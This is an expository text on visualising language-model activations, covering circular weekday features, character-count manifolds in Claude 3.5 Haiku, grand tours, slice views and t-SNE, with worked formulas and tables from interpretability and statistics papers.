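In two studies of language models, researchers combined several plots into a shape that no single plot showed in full, much as an engineer combines front, top and side views. They first reduced the activations to a small subspace instead of plotting them whole. After finding the shape, they edited activations to test whether the model used it.

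### Isolating a subspace

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found their subspaces with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separately trained tool with a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. It rewrites each activation as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

in which the amounts fᵢ are never negative and nearly all of them are zero. The dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 small had about 25,000 directions. The one for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had 65,536.

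Suppose some of the activations lie on a circle. A few directions could rebuild every point on it, but most of them would have to be active at once. Training penalises that, so the SAE tends to spread many directions around the circle, and each point activates only the nearest ones. Neighbouring directions are then similar to each other, and a chain of similar neighbours runs all the way round. The method looks for such groups:

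1. Sort the dictionary's directions into clusters by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions.
2. Rebuild every activation from the directions in one cluster, leaving out all the others. Skip tokens that activate none of them.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and plot pairs of components.

On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, this recovered both circles almost exactly.

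The researchers then inspected by eye about 500 of GPT-2's 1,000 clusters and about 2,000 of Mistral's roughly 2,700. The most interesting clusters in GPT-2 were for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for days and months.

The search was large and found only a few circles, so chance has to be ruled out. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, counting mirror images as one. Four components give six two-dimensional views of a cluster, so even if every view showed a ring, the chance of the days falling in calendar order in one of them would be at most one in 60. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in three million. Both circles also appeared in two separately trained models, so luck isn't a plausible explanation.

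### The weekday cone

The weekday circle appears in a plot of PC2 against PC3. PC1 measures intensity, or how strongly a token activates the cluster as a whole. This is probably a side effect of the method. The directions in a cluster point roughly the same way and the SAE only adds them in positive amounts, so stronger activity moves a point further out along their common direction. Intensity also sets the radius of the circle, which is why Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

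In an idealised version, a token with intensity r and a day at angle θ has the coordinates

(hr, r cos θ, r sin θ)

where h is a constant. The three views are then the ones an engineer would draw for a cone:

| Components | What the view shows |
|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | A triangle, with its tip at zero intensity |
| PC1 and PC3 | Another triangle |
| PC2 and PC3 | A circle, with the days in order |

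The default plot, PC1 against PC2, hides the order of the days. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, so they fall on the same line in that view, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The PC2–PC3 view separates all seven days but doesn't distinguish intensity from other reasons a point might lie further out. If readers can match each token across views, any two of the three views give all three coordinates.

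Other clusters needed a different pair. For the years of the 20th century, the circle was clearest in PC3 and PC4.

### Scoring the planes

A ring is easy to recognise on a plot, but the researchers also wanted a numerical test that didn't depend on visual judgment. It tests whether two coordinates form a single feature or are separate quantities plotted together. The researchers define two ways a two-dimensional feature can break up. Its parts may be independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or they may never be active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction.

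The separability index S tests whether some rotation of a plot's axes makes its two coordinates independent. It is the smallest estimated mutual information between the coordinates across 1,000 rotation angles. Mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. For a Gaussian cloud, S is zero because such a rotation exists. For a ring, S is above zero because at every angle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two short ranges.

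The mixture index tests for parts that are active at different times. The computer searches for the straight line whose immediate surroundings contain the most points:

M = the largest share of points within 0.1σ of a line

where σ is the root-mean-square distance of all the points from that line. A high M suggests that some direction in the plane is usually switched off.

In the PC2–PC3 view, the weekdays scored S = 0.9506 bits and M = 0.4750. These scores are better than those of typical clusters, but not extreme. They fall between the scores of an artificial feature built to be irreducible (2.68 bits and 0.18) and those of an artificial mixture (0.37 bits and 0.64).

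A cluster usually has more than two dimensions, and searching every rotation would take too long, so Engels and colleagues scored four planes for each GPT-2 cluster (PCs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5) and averaged the results. Ranked by S × (1 − M), the weekdays came 9th out of 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two indices dropped the months to 105th. Averaging also lowers the score of a circle that shows up in only one plane, and a circle in PC2 and PC4 would not be scored directly because none of the four planes pairs those components. The scores can help draw up a shortlist, but many high-scoring clusters had no obvious meaning.

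### Changing the day inside the model

This evidence doesn't show whether a model uses the circle. To find out, the researchers used 49 prompts that require counting around the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a clear circle on a plot doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it.

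The intervention worked as follows:

1. Record the activations at the day token for all the prompts, and reduce them to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to a circle on which the days are evenly spaced.
3. In a new run, move the activation's position on the circle to a different day. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts.
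4. Compare the scores that the model gives to the original answer and to the answer for the new day.

In the early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 of Mistral, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt, so editing the original token no longer matters.

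Step 2 uses the day labels, which calls for caution. Pires and Branco's theorem implies that, given six or more dimensions, a linear map could place the averages for seven days on a circle in any order. Limiting the map to five components removes that guarantee but still leaves a good deal of freedom. A second experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers repeated the intervention in the plane they had found by clustering, before any days were involved in choosing it. At layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's score was on average 2.01 points below the new one's, compared with 2.58 points for a circle fitted directly to the prompts at that layer. When they used the same two maps at layer 6, the clustered plane still produced a gap of 2.32 points, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

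They also moved the point to positions that no real prompt produces, sweeping the angle through a full turn and the radius from 0 to 2. The angle largely determined which day Mistral gave as its answer. Phrases for times between two days also land between those days. For example, "very late on Monday" falls on the Tuesday side of Monday. In the cluster from Mistral's SAE, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

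Because step 3 replaces the rest of the activation with an average, the experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer when nothing else identifies the day. In an ordinary run, other parts of the activation may also encode the day.

### Character counts in six dimensions

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in a line of text. A lot of text has a fixed maximum line width, and a language model predicting it must also predict the line breaks. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded activations from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

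The first test used a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. After layer 1, the probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This result does not establish that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line.

That doesn't follow, because a probe looks for one useful direction and ignores the rest. Take a helix:

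(cos t, sin t, t/10)

The third coordinate gives t exactly, so a linear probe for t would score a perfect 1. That score would not show that the curve also winds around in the other two coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the researchers plotted them in two three-dimensional plots. In PCs 1–3 the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in PCs 4–6 they form a more complicated twist.

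The plots share no axis, but their points can be matched by count, so together they give all six coordinates. The later components add structure that the first three do not show. Waves of different frequencies describe the curve well, explaining at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components. Slow waves separate counts that are far apart, while fast waves separate nearby counts, as the minute hand of a clock separates times at which the hour hand has hardly moved.

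The 95 per cent figure alone is weak evidence, since a random walk would put about 91 per cent of its variance into six components. Other findings are stronger evidence. The researchers found ten dictionary features, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges for higher counts. Activations rebuilt from only these ten features closely reproduced the curve. The similarities between the averages also have a pattern that a random walk would not produce.

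### Why the curve ripples

The averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine similarity between their averages falls below zero and then rises above zero again. In a random walk, the distance between two points keeps growing with the number of steps between them, so the similarity wouldn't rise again.

The explanation that Gurnee and colleagues give is that the model has to fit many distinct values into few dimensions. Ideally, each count would resemble its close neighbours and have zero similarity to all the others. That is easy in 150 dimensions. To see what happens with fewer, it helps to place the counts around a circle, which avoids complications at the ends. The ideal similarity then depends only on the angle Δ between two counts, and the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are waves. The best approximation in five dimensions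 keeps the constant and the two slowest waves. If all of these have equal weight, the similarity becomes

s(Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

| Angle between two counts | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

Forming a sharp peak requires high-frequency waves. Without them, the similarity overshoots and swings back, an effect that also occurs in audio and image processing, where engineers call it ringing.

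A simulation with no language model confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Ripples appear whenever many ordered values share a small space and must stay distinct from each other, so ripples alone are not a sign of a special counting mechanism.

A curved path is a better way to store counts from 1 to 150 than a straight line, because it can keep all the activations at a similar length and still leave room between neighbours. On a straight line, if neighbouring counts were far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the activation for 150 would be much longer than the one for 1, and the model's normalisation steps would shrink that difference.

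### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace in two ways. First, they removed it at one early layer by setting an activation's coordinates along the leading components to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that the model uses the subspace for a specific purpose. They warn that a subspace found by PCA may also carry other features, but think this is less of a problem here because the count is active at nearly every token.

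The second test replaced one count with another. In the test prompt, the current line had reached 42 characters out of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", wouldn't fit. For a range of counts c, the researchers changed the activation a to

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the averages for those counts. They did this at three early layers, for the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

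This edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so it is closer to the model's normal operation than the weekday intervention, which replaced the rest with an average. However, the edit used only one prompt, while the removal test covered a set of texts.

### Attention heads as further views

The model also has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the activation at one token by one matrix and the activation at another token by a second matrix, and attends strongly if the two resulting vectors point in similar directions. They have far fewer coordinates than the activations, so each head in effect compares its own projections of the activations.

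Line width also has a curve, similar to the one for character count. In activation space, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The matrices of one attention head, called a boundary head, raise the maximum similarity to nearly 1 and align each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

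One such head isn't enough to separate all the values, because its output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads line up the curves at different offsets, so their outputs change most over different ranges. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of three heads' outputs is a curve in two dimensions on which all the values are separate and evenly spaced. The added heads help in the same way as an auxiliary view of a solid, which can separate points that overlap in another view.

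### What the averages leave out

The curve in the plots is made of averages. Averaging 10,000 tokens shrinks random scatter by a factor of 100, so 150 averages can form a thin line even if the individual tokens form a thick cloud. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the character count from single tokens, and the typical error was about 5 characters, so individual tokens with counts of 42 and 43 overlap heavily.

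Averaging also merges tokens that have the same character count but differ in other ways. Three features in the model are active at around 20 to 45 characters. One is active for lines of any width, another mainly for wide lines, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full. The averages combine these cases into one point per count. If the activations for narrow and wide lines formed two separate curves, the averages would trace a path between them, possibly through a region that contains no tokens.

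The weekday plots leave out different information. They show individual tokens, so some scatter is visible, but only within the cluster's subspace. Rebuilding the activations from one cluster removes everything else, including whatever the SAE failed to capture.

The plots of token position by Ning and colleagues also show averages, reduced to six components and plotted in all 15 pairs. Every GPT-2 plot shows a clear pattern. For LLaMa, plots of the early components show a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, and plots of later components show no pattern. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and earlier work had shown that these vectors form a helix. LLaMa handles position inside its attention heads. The contrast between the models is informative, but the 15 GPT-2 plots all show the same six-dimensional curve, so they count as one finding. The averages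 also can't show whether LLaMa's tail comes from its position method or from tokens becoming more alike as the preceding text grows.

Choosing the variable in advance makes these plots readable, but a plot of averages by character count can only show how activations vary with character count. Gurnee and colleagues report that their early attempts with probes went badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for until the dictionary features gave them the idea.

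### Other models and other quantities

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found partial support in a second model, Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of one part of a layer. At layer 20, they found eight features with clear peaks at particular positions in the line, and seven of them closely followed the activity of a single neuron. So features that divide a line into overlapping ranges also occur outside Claude, and in Gemma most of them correspond to neurons that the network had before anyone trained a dictionary. This is evidence for the features behind the curve, but it doesn't test the six-dimensional shape.

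Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, repeated the averaging method with other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and in Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The results varied a lot:

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column in a table | 1 |
| Row in a table | 1 to 4, depending on the model |
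| Indentation of Python code | 2 to 3 in most cases |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 4 to 5, in no clear order |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the first two rows as replications of the curve in Claude, which seems too generous. If one component holds over 90 per cent of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, unlike a curve that needs six dimensions. For brackets in the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 points in its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier and a tight group would also produce a single dominant component, even without an ordered scale. Indentation also has only six levels, and six averages can span at most five dimensions.

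Being able to read a quantity from activations doesn't guarantee that it forms a neat shape. A linear probe could read number size moderately well, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new data, but the averages formed no orderly curve.

To test the subspaces, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position along the top three components with that of a token with a different value. For indentation in the larger Gemma model, a probe's accuracy fell from 95 to 28 per cent, while replacing three random directions made almost no difference. This shows that the information is concentrated in those directions, but not that the model relies on them, because the experiment measured the probe and not the text the model produced. They also point out that even when the averages form a simple curve, single tokens may not lie near it.

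### One curve or several overlapping features

A curve can appear even if the network has no use for the curve as a whole. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions and become active one after another, with some overlap. As the underlying quantity increases, the activation moves through

(1, 0, 0) → (½, ½, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, ½, ½) → (0, 0, 1)

This is a bent path in three dimensions. With ten features that rise and fall gradually, it becomes a smooth curve in ten dimensions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the curved structures found in earlier studies are consistent with this explanation. They show that small sets of features can reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours, and that features that tend to be active together are enough, even if their directions are unrelated. Their experiments used embedding models,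 which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, rather than the inner layers of a model that writes text.

For the character counts, this can't be the full explanation. If the features had perpendicular directions, two counts that share no active features would have no similarity however far apart they were, and there would be no rebound. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the directions of the ten features ripple just as the averages do. Peng and colleagues could reply that related directions result from a dictionary that is too small or allows too few active features. In their own SAEs, the median similarity between features for the first letters of words fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from about 33,000 to 131,000 directions. But Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found much the same counting features, with ripples in each. The averages also ripple, and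 they are calculated without a dictionary.

The weekday circle is harder to interpret. If each day had a separate perpendicular direction, the seven days would all be equally far apart, and PCA would put them in order only by chance. But if each day also slightly activated the features for the days before and after it, neighbouring days would be closer together and PCA would produce the circle. Moving a point around that circle would then strengthen each day's feature in turn. The angle would therefore determine the answer under both accounts, as it did in Mistral, so the sweep can't distinguish between them.

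## Moving views and slices

Someone looking at several still plots has to work out how the views relate. An animation can show this by rotating the data gradually, so that each dot moves from its place in one view to its place in another. The best-known animation of this kind is the grand tour, which Daniel Asimov described in 1985.

### How a tour works

A tour repeats three steps:

1. Choose a target plane. In a grand tour, the computer picks one at random from all possible planes.
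2. Rotate the viewing plane towards the target in small steps.
3. At each step, project the points onto the current plane and redraw the plot.

*Dynamical projections for the visualization of PDFSense data* (2018), a particle physics paper, describes the result as a "continuous movie". Each frame is an orthographic view, so groups separated by a gap in any frame are also separated in the full space.

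The simplest case is a rotation from the plane of the first two coordinates to the plane of the third and fourth. If a token appears at y₁ in the first plot and at y₂ in the second, then after a rotation through an angle θ it appears at

y(θ) = cos θ · y₁ + sin θ · y₂

The token at (3, 1, −2, 5) starts at (3, 1) and ends at (−2, 5). At the start, its velocity is (−2, 5) per radian, which is also its position in the second plot. A viewer who notices where a dot is and how it is moving therefore has information about all four coordinates at once. (The viewer also has to know which way the rotation goes. A Necker cube with its depth reversed, turning the opposite way, produces the same animation.)

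Motion also distinguishes two shapes discussed earlier, the closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) and the torus (cos s, sin s, cos t, sin t), which both look like a circle in each of these two plots. Halfway through the rotation, the curve appears as a closed line with a small loop inside it, while the torus fills a disc.

*dtour* (2026), a browser-based tour program, animates every change of view smoothly so that people can follow a point instead of having to find it again.

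### Watching a classifier learn

In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) applied the method to small image classifiers. They trained each network for 99 epochs, or passes through the training images, and recorded its activations throughout. For each image, the final layer produced ten positive numbers that add up to 1, each giving the network's confidence in one class. With these numbers as coordinates, an image that the network classifies with full confidence lies at one of ten corners.

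PCA helps little here. If equal numbers of images are at each of the ten corners, nine components each explain a ninth of the variance. The first two together explain only 22 per cent, and their ranking above the other seven is arbitrary.

Li and colleagues visualised the training of a network that learned to recognise eight of the ten handwritten digits early on, but began to recognise the digit 1 only at epoch 14 and the digit 7 only at epoch 21. They kept the viewing plane fixed while the data changed from epoch to epoch, which made it easy to see the 1s and later the 7s move to their own corners. The change was hard to spot in t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same epochs, where all the dots moved because each dot's position depends on all the others. A line chart of the error for each digit also shows both events, but Li and colleagues point out that someone has to suspect a difference between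 the digits before drawing that chart.

Another network classified pictures of clothing and sometimes confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The program lets the user build a view by dragging the ten corners around the screen, and the researchers arranged these three classes in a triangle. An image lands in the middle of a side if the network splits its confidence equally between two classes, and in the centre if it splits it equally among all three. Late in training, most of the uncertain images lay along the sides, with few between sandals and ankle boots, so the network was mostly confusing two kinds of shoe at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. A UMAP plot isolated the three kinds of shoe but couldn't show the difference between these two patterns of confusion.

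An empty centre is better evidence than a full one, because the simplest view of this kind uses only the three chosen outputs. An image that the network confidently classifies as a bag, one of the other seven classes, also lands in the centre. The researcher has to check the other outputs before interpreting a dot there as three-way confusion.

### The number of possible planes

These experiments used a ten-dimensional space, and wider layers have far more planes to search. The view of a solid depends on the direction of the line of sight, which can be given by two numbers, like latitude and longitude. In d dimensions, each of the projection plane's two axes can tilt towards any of the d − 2 directions outside the plane, so there are 2(d − 2) independent ways to change the view. That is 16 for the classifier's output layer and 1,532 for GPT-2 small.

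To see how much this matters, take the earlier pair of clusters, with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 6 units apart. Suppose a viewer notices them whenever the plot shows the centres at least 4 units apart. The view must then keep at least 16/36 of the squared distance. From the beta distribution given earlier, the probability that a random plane does so is

(1 − 16/36)^((d − 2)/2) = (5/9)^((d − 2)/2)

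| Dimensions | Independent ways to change the view | Random views that show the two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 16 | 10% |
| 50 | 96 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 768 | 1,532 | about 1 in 10⁹⁸ |

A grand tour that switches to an unrelated view every two seconds would typically take about 20 seconds to show the clusters in ten dimensions and about a month in 50. In 768 dimensions, it would never show them in practice.

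*Hole or Grain?* (Laa, Cook and colleagues, 2020) uses the term squint angle for how far a view can be from the best one before the structure stops being visible. The squint angle for these clusters is large, at 48 degrees, but a random plane in 768 dimensions typically lies about 87 degrees from the line joining their centres. This is the same problem as most random views looking nearly Gaussian, and animating the views doesn't remove it.

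### Guided tours and current tools

A guided tour replaces random targets with chosen ones. The targets can come from projection pursuit, or a researcher can pick them in advance.

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, compared planned and random tours inside two image classifiers. At each layer, they took the first principal component of the images in each of the ten classes as a direction. The planned tour moved between planes that each contained two of these directions, such as those for cars and trucks, while the random tour moved between random planes in the ten-dimensional space the directions span. The random tour showed ten comet-shaped clusters spreading out from a common core, but it was hard to see how they were related. The planned tour showed, for example, that in one late layer the aeroplane and truck clusters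 were at right angles, and that part of the truck cluster bent towards the cars.

The comparison is useful because both tours covered the same space, although the researchers judged the results by eye. They chose directions of greatest variance, which make a cluster look as long as possible but don't create separate groups. In the middle layers of the clothing network, the bags formed two groups pointing in opposite directions. Bags in one group had handles that stood well above the bag, while the other group mixed clutch bags with satchels. A histogram along the bag direction had two clear peaks by layer 27 of 177, which almost merged by the last layers. The training had not rewarded the network for distinguishing types of bag.

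A practical approach for a language model is to isolate a small subspace and then tour it. The planes in a six-dimensional subspace, such as the one that contains most of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, form a family of only eight dimensions.

The program *dtour* accepts any sequence of planes and runs smoothly on a laptop with five million points, far more than the 131,072 GPT-2 activations that Ning and colleagues recorded at each place. Its text example uses the output of four embedding models, not a language model's activations, for the titles and abstracts of three million scientific papers. The program first makes a two-dimensional UMAP layout for each model, then animates the change from one layout to the next. The frames in between help people follow a paper across layouts, but they aren't views of any model's activation space.

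The same paper uses a tour through successive pairs of the first eight principal components to check a UMAP layout of 276,000 cells from mouse embryos. UMAP shows the blood cells as an isolated cluster, while the tour shows no comparable separation. The paper treats such a difference as a sign that UMAP created the gap. This inference is too strong, because two groups can overlap in every view of the tour and still be separate along a direction that combines several components.

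### Slices and codimension

A tour can also show slices, which keep only the points near the viewing plane, like section views in a technical drawing. In the notation used for planar views, the distance of an activation x from a plane through the origin is

v = ‖x − PᵀPx‖

and the slice consists of the points with v less than some limit h. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, combine this with a grand tour. As the plane turns, the program draws the points inside the slice as large black dots and the others as small grey ones. In three dimensions, the slice is a flat slab of thickness 2h. In higher dimensions, it includes every point within h of the plane in any of the d − 2 perpendicular directions.

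Furnas and Buja (1994) explain in *Prosection views* that projections easily show structure of low dimension, while slices easily show structure of low codimension. A structure's codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the structure, so a surface has codimension 1 in three dimensions and codimension 766 in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small.

A curve usually still looks like a curve after projection onto a plane, but a structure with two or more dimensions usually fills an area, which hides its shape. In an exact slice, if the plane meets a structure of m dimensions in a space of d dimensions, their intersection usually has m + 2 − d dimensions, or 2 minus the structure's codimension (d − m). A structure of codimension 1 therefore appears as a curve, and one of codimension 2 as isolated points. If the codimension is higher, the plane usually misses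 the structure altogether.

Many structures have too many dimensions to show clearly in a projection and too high a codimension to show up well in a slice. Furnas and Buja combine the two methods in a prosection, which slices the data in only some directions and projects what remains. For example, the torus (cos s, sin s, cos t, sin t) is a surface in four dimensions. A typical projection of it fills an area, and a typical exact planar slice contains at most a few points. Keeping only the points whose first coordinate is close to zero leaves two thin loops, one where sin s is near 1 and one where it is near −1, and a projection shows both clearly. In general, m − 1 conditions of this kind reduce an m-dimensional structure to a curve.

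### A hollow sphere and a solid ball

Suppose points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with nothing inside. In a planar view through the centre, let r be a dot's distance from the middle of the plot. The share of the dots within distance r is

1 − (1 − r²)^((d − 2)/2)

Dividing the rate at which this share grows by the circumference 2πr gives the density of dots on the plot, which is proportional to

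(1 − r²)^((d − 4)/2)

In three dimensions, the exponent is −½ and the dots are densest near the rim, so the sphere looks hollow. In four dimensions, the exponent is zero and the view is an evenly filled disc. In more than four, the dots are densest in the middle, even though the sphere is empty there.

For a solid ball, Laa, Cook and Lee (2020), in *Burning sage*, give the share of dots within distance r as 1 − (1 − r²)^(d/2). The density then has the exponent (d − 2)/2, so a solid ball looks the same as a hollow sphere with two more dimensions. The difference between hollow and solid quickly disappears as d grows:

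| Dimensions | Hollow sphere: radius holding half the dots | Solid ball: radius holding half the dots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A grand tour can't reveal the hollow either, because both shapes look the same from every direction.

*Burning sage* describes a display that partly corrects the crowding. It moves each dot outwards, from r to √(1 − (1 − r²)^(d/2)), so that a solid ball fills the disc evenly. In a tour of 4,590 cells from mouse retinas, this made it easier to see that one group of cells was separate from two others, which still overlapped in most frames. However, each dot's new position depends only on its old one and the chosen settings, so the display can't recover anything the projection discarded.

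A slice distinguishes a hollow sphere from a solid ball. Every point on the hollow sphere satisfies r² + v² = 1, so the points with v below h lie in a ring between radii √(1 − h²) and 1. With h = 0.1, the ring has an inner radius of 0.995 and the rest of the disc is empty, whereas the same slice through a solid ball fills the disc.

### Why slices run out of points

The ring appears only if the slice contains enough points. For the hollow sphere, the share of points in the slice is h^(d − 2). For a solid ball of radius 1, *Hole or Grain?* gives the share as

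½ h^(d − 2) (d − (d − 2)h²)

With h = 0.1, the slice contains about 15 per cent of the points in three dimensions, 2 per cent in four and 0.2 per cent in five. In ten dimensions, it contains about five points in 100 million, so with a sample of 131,072 points it would usually be empty.

A thicker slice contains more points but shows less detail. In their slice tour, Laa, Cook and Valencia increase h with the number of dimensions d, using h = 0.1^(1/(d − 2)) by default for data of radius 1. This gives 0.1 in three dimensions, 0.46 in five and 0.997 in 768. In 768 dimensions, the slice therefore extends almost as far as the sphere. The slice still contains a tenth of the points on a hollow sphere, but the empty space in the middle of the ring shrinks to a radius of about 0.08.

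Slices have worked well on data with few dimensions. For example, a classic five-dimensional artificial data set from 1986, presented as measurements of pollen grains, has a dense pattern in the middle. Ordinary projections generally hide the pattern, but a thin slice shows that something is there, and zooming in reveals the word "EUREKA".

Prosections discard points more slowly because they slice in fewer directions. If each condition keeps a tenth of the points, about five conditions reduce 131,072 points to roughly one. A surface needs only one condition, but a 20-dimensional manifold needs 19, which would require about 10¹⁹ points to leave even one.

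The shortage of points affects recorded data, but researchers studying a model's behaviour can generate as many points as they like. Laa, Cook and colleagues trained a classifier to identify where Italian olive oils came from, using four of the fatty acids measured in 572 oils. They then generated points throughout the four-dimensional space and recorded the classifier's prediction at each one. A slice showed a curved boundary around the region the classifier assigned to West Liguria, which the projection of the same points hid. Engels and colleagues did something similar with Mistral when they varied the weekday angle and radius while holding the rest of the activation at its average. This gave a slice of the model's behaviour with no shortage of points, although many of them are activations that no real text would produce.

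### How much extra views help people

Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, compared a flat plot, a three-dimensional plot that the viewer could rotate, and a scatterplot matrix. They reduced 75 data sets with four methods: PCA, a version of PCA that is less sensitive to outliers, t-SNE, and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which preserves distances as closely as possible. After they excluded the combinations that failed to run, they had 816 displays.

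Every display used colour to mark known classes. Two trained people, one of them Sedlmair, each spent about 80 hours rating from 1 to 5 how clearly each class stood apart from the others. Their ratings agreed well. The researchers counted an extra view as helpful if it raised the rating of any class by at least two points. They counted the rotatable plot as helpful only if it also improved on the scatterplot matrix.

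| Reduction method | Flat plot was enough | Scatterplot matrix helped | Rotatable plot helped further | No display showed the classes | Method failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust PCA | 36 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| MDS | 47 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| t-SNE | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| All four together | 63 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With PCA alone, extra views helped for 21 of the 74 data sets that ran. When viewers could also switch to another reduction method, a single flat plot was enough for 63 of the 75, and the rotatable plot never added anything, even though 24 of the data sets were artificial, with tangled classes intended as the best case for a three-dimensional display.

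The result is a reason not to assume that motion always helps, but the study didn't test the grand tour. A rotatable plot shows only three reduced dimensions, while the scatterplot matrices showed up to seven. Li and colleagues also note that research comparing animation with side-by-side plots has reached no general agreement.

The task was also easier than exploring activations. The data sets had a median of seven original dimensions and a maximum of 159, and the viewers only had to judge whether coloured classes were separate. Sedlmair and colleagues deliberately left out the harder task of working out an overall shape from several views. They considered it unimportant for checking clusters, but it is essential for recognising a cone or a six-dimensional curve.

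When a scatterplot matrix did help, viewers needed only 2.7 of its plots on average. In one real dataset of industry indices, the classes were separated in the plot of the second and third principal components, the same pair that revealed the weekday circle in GPT-2.

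## Nonlinear maps and embeddings built from several views

Every frame of a tour is an orthographic view, so one rule, y = Px, places all the dots. Many published pictures of activations come from t-SNE or UMAP, which move dots around the page until points that are neighbours in the full space are mostly neighbours on the map. These programs have no projection matrix, so two of their maps can't serve as a front view and a top view. A few other methods apply the engineer's idea literally, by taking several sets of distances and building a three-dimensional object whose views match them.

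### How t-SNE arranges the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how it works before proving some of its limits:

1. For each activation xᵢ, the program gives every other activation xⱼ a probability of being its neighbour. The probability falls quickly with distance:

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

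2. The program chooses each σᵢ to give these probabilities a perplexity that the user has set. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours, so 30 equally likely neighbours have a perplexity of 30. Points in crowded regions get a small σᵢ and isolated points a large one.
3. For each pair, the program combines the probabilities in the two directions into p(i, j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of points.
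4. It gives every point a starting position yᵢ on the page and computes a similarity for each pair of dots:

   q(i, j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

5. It moves the dots in small steps to reduce the cost Σ p(i, j) log(p(i, j)/q(i, j)). Two dots attract each other if p is greater than q and repel each other if q is greater. The program stops when small moves no longer help, which may not be the best arrangement overall.

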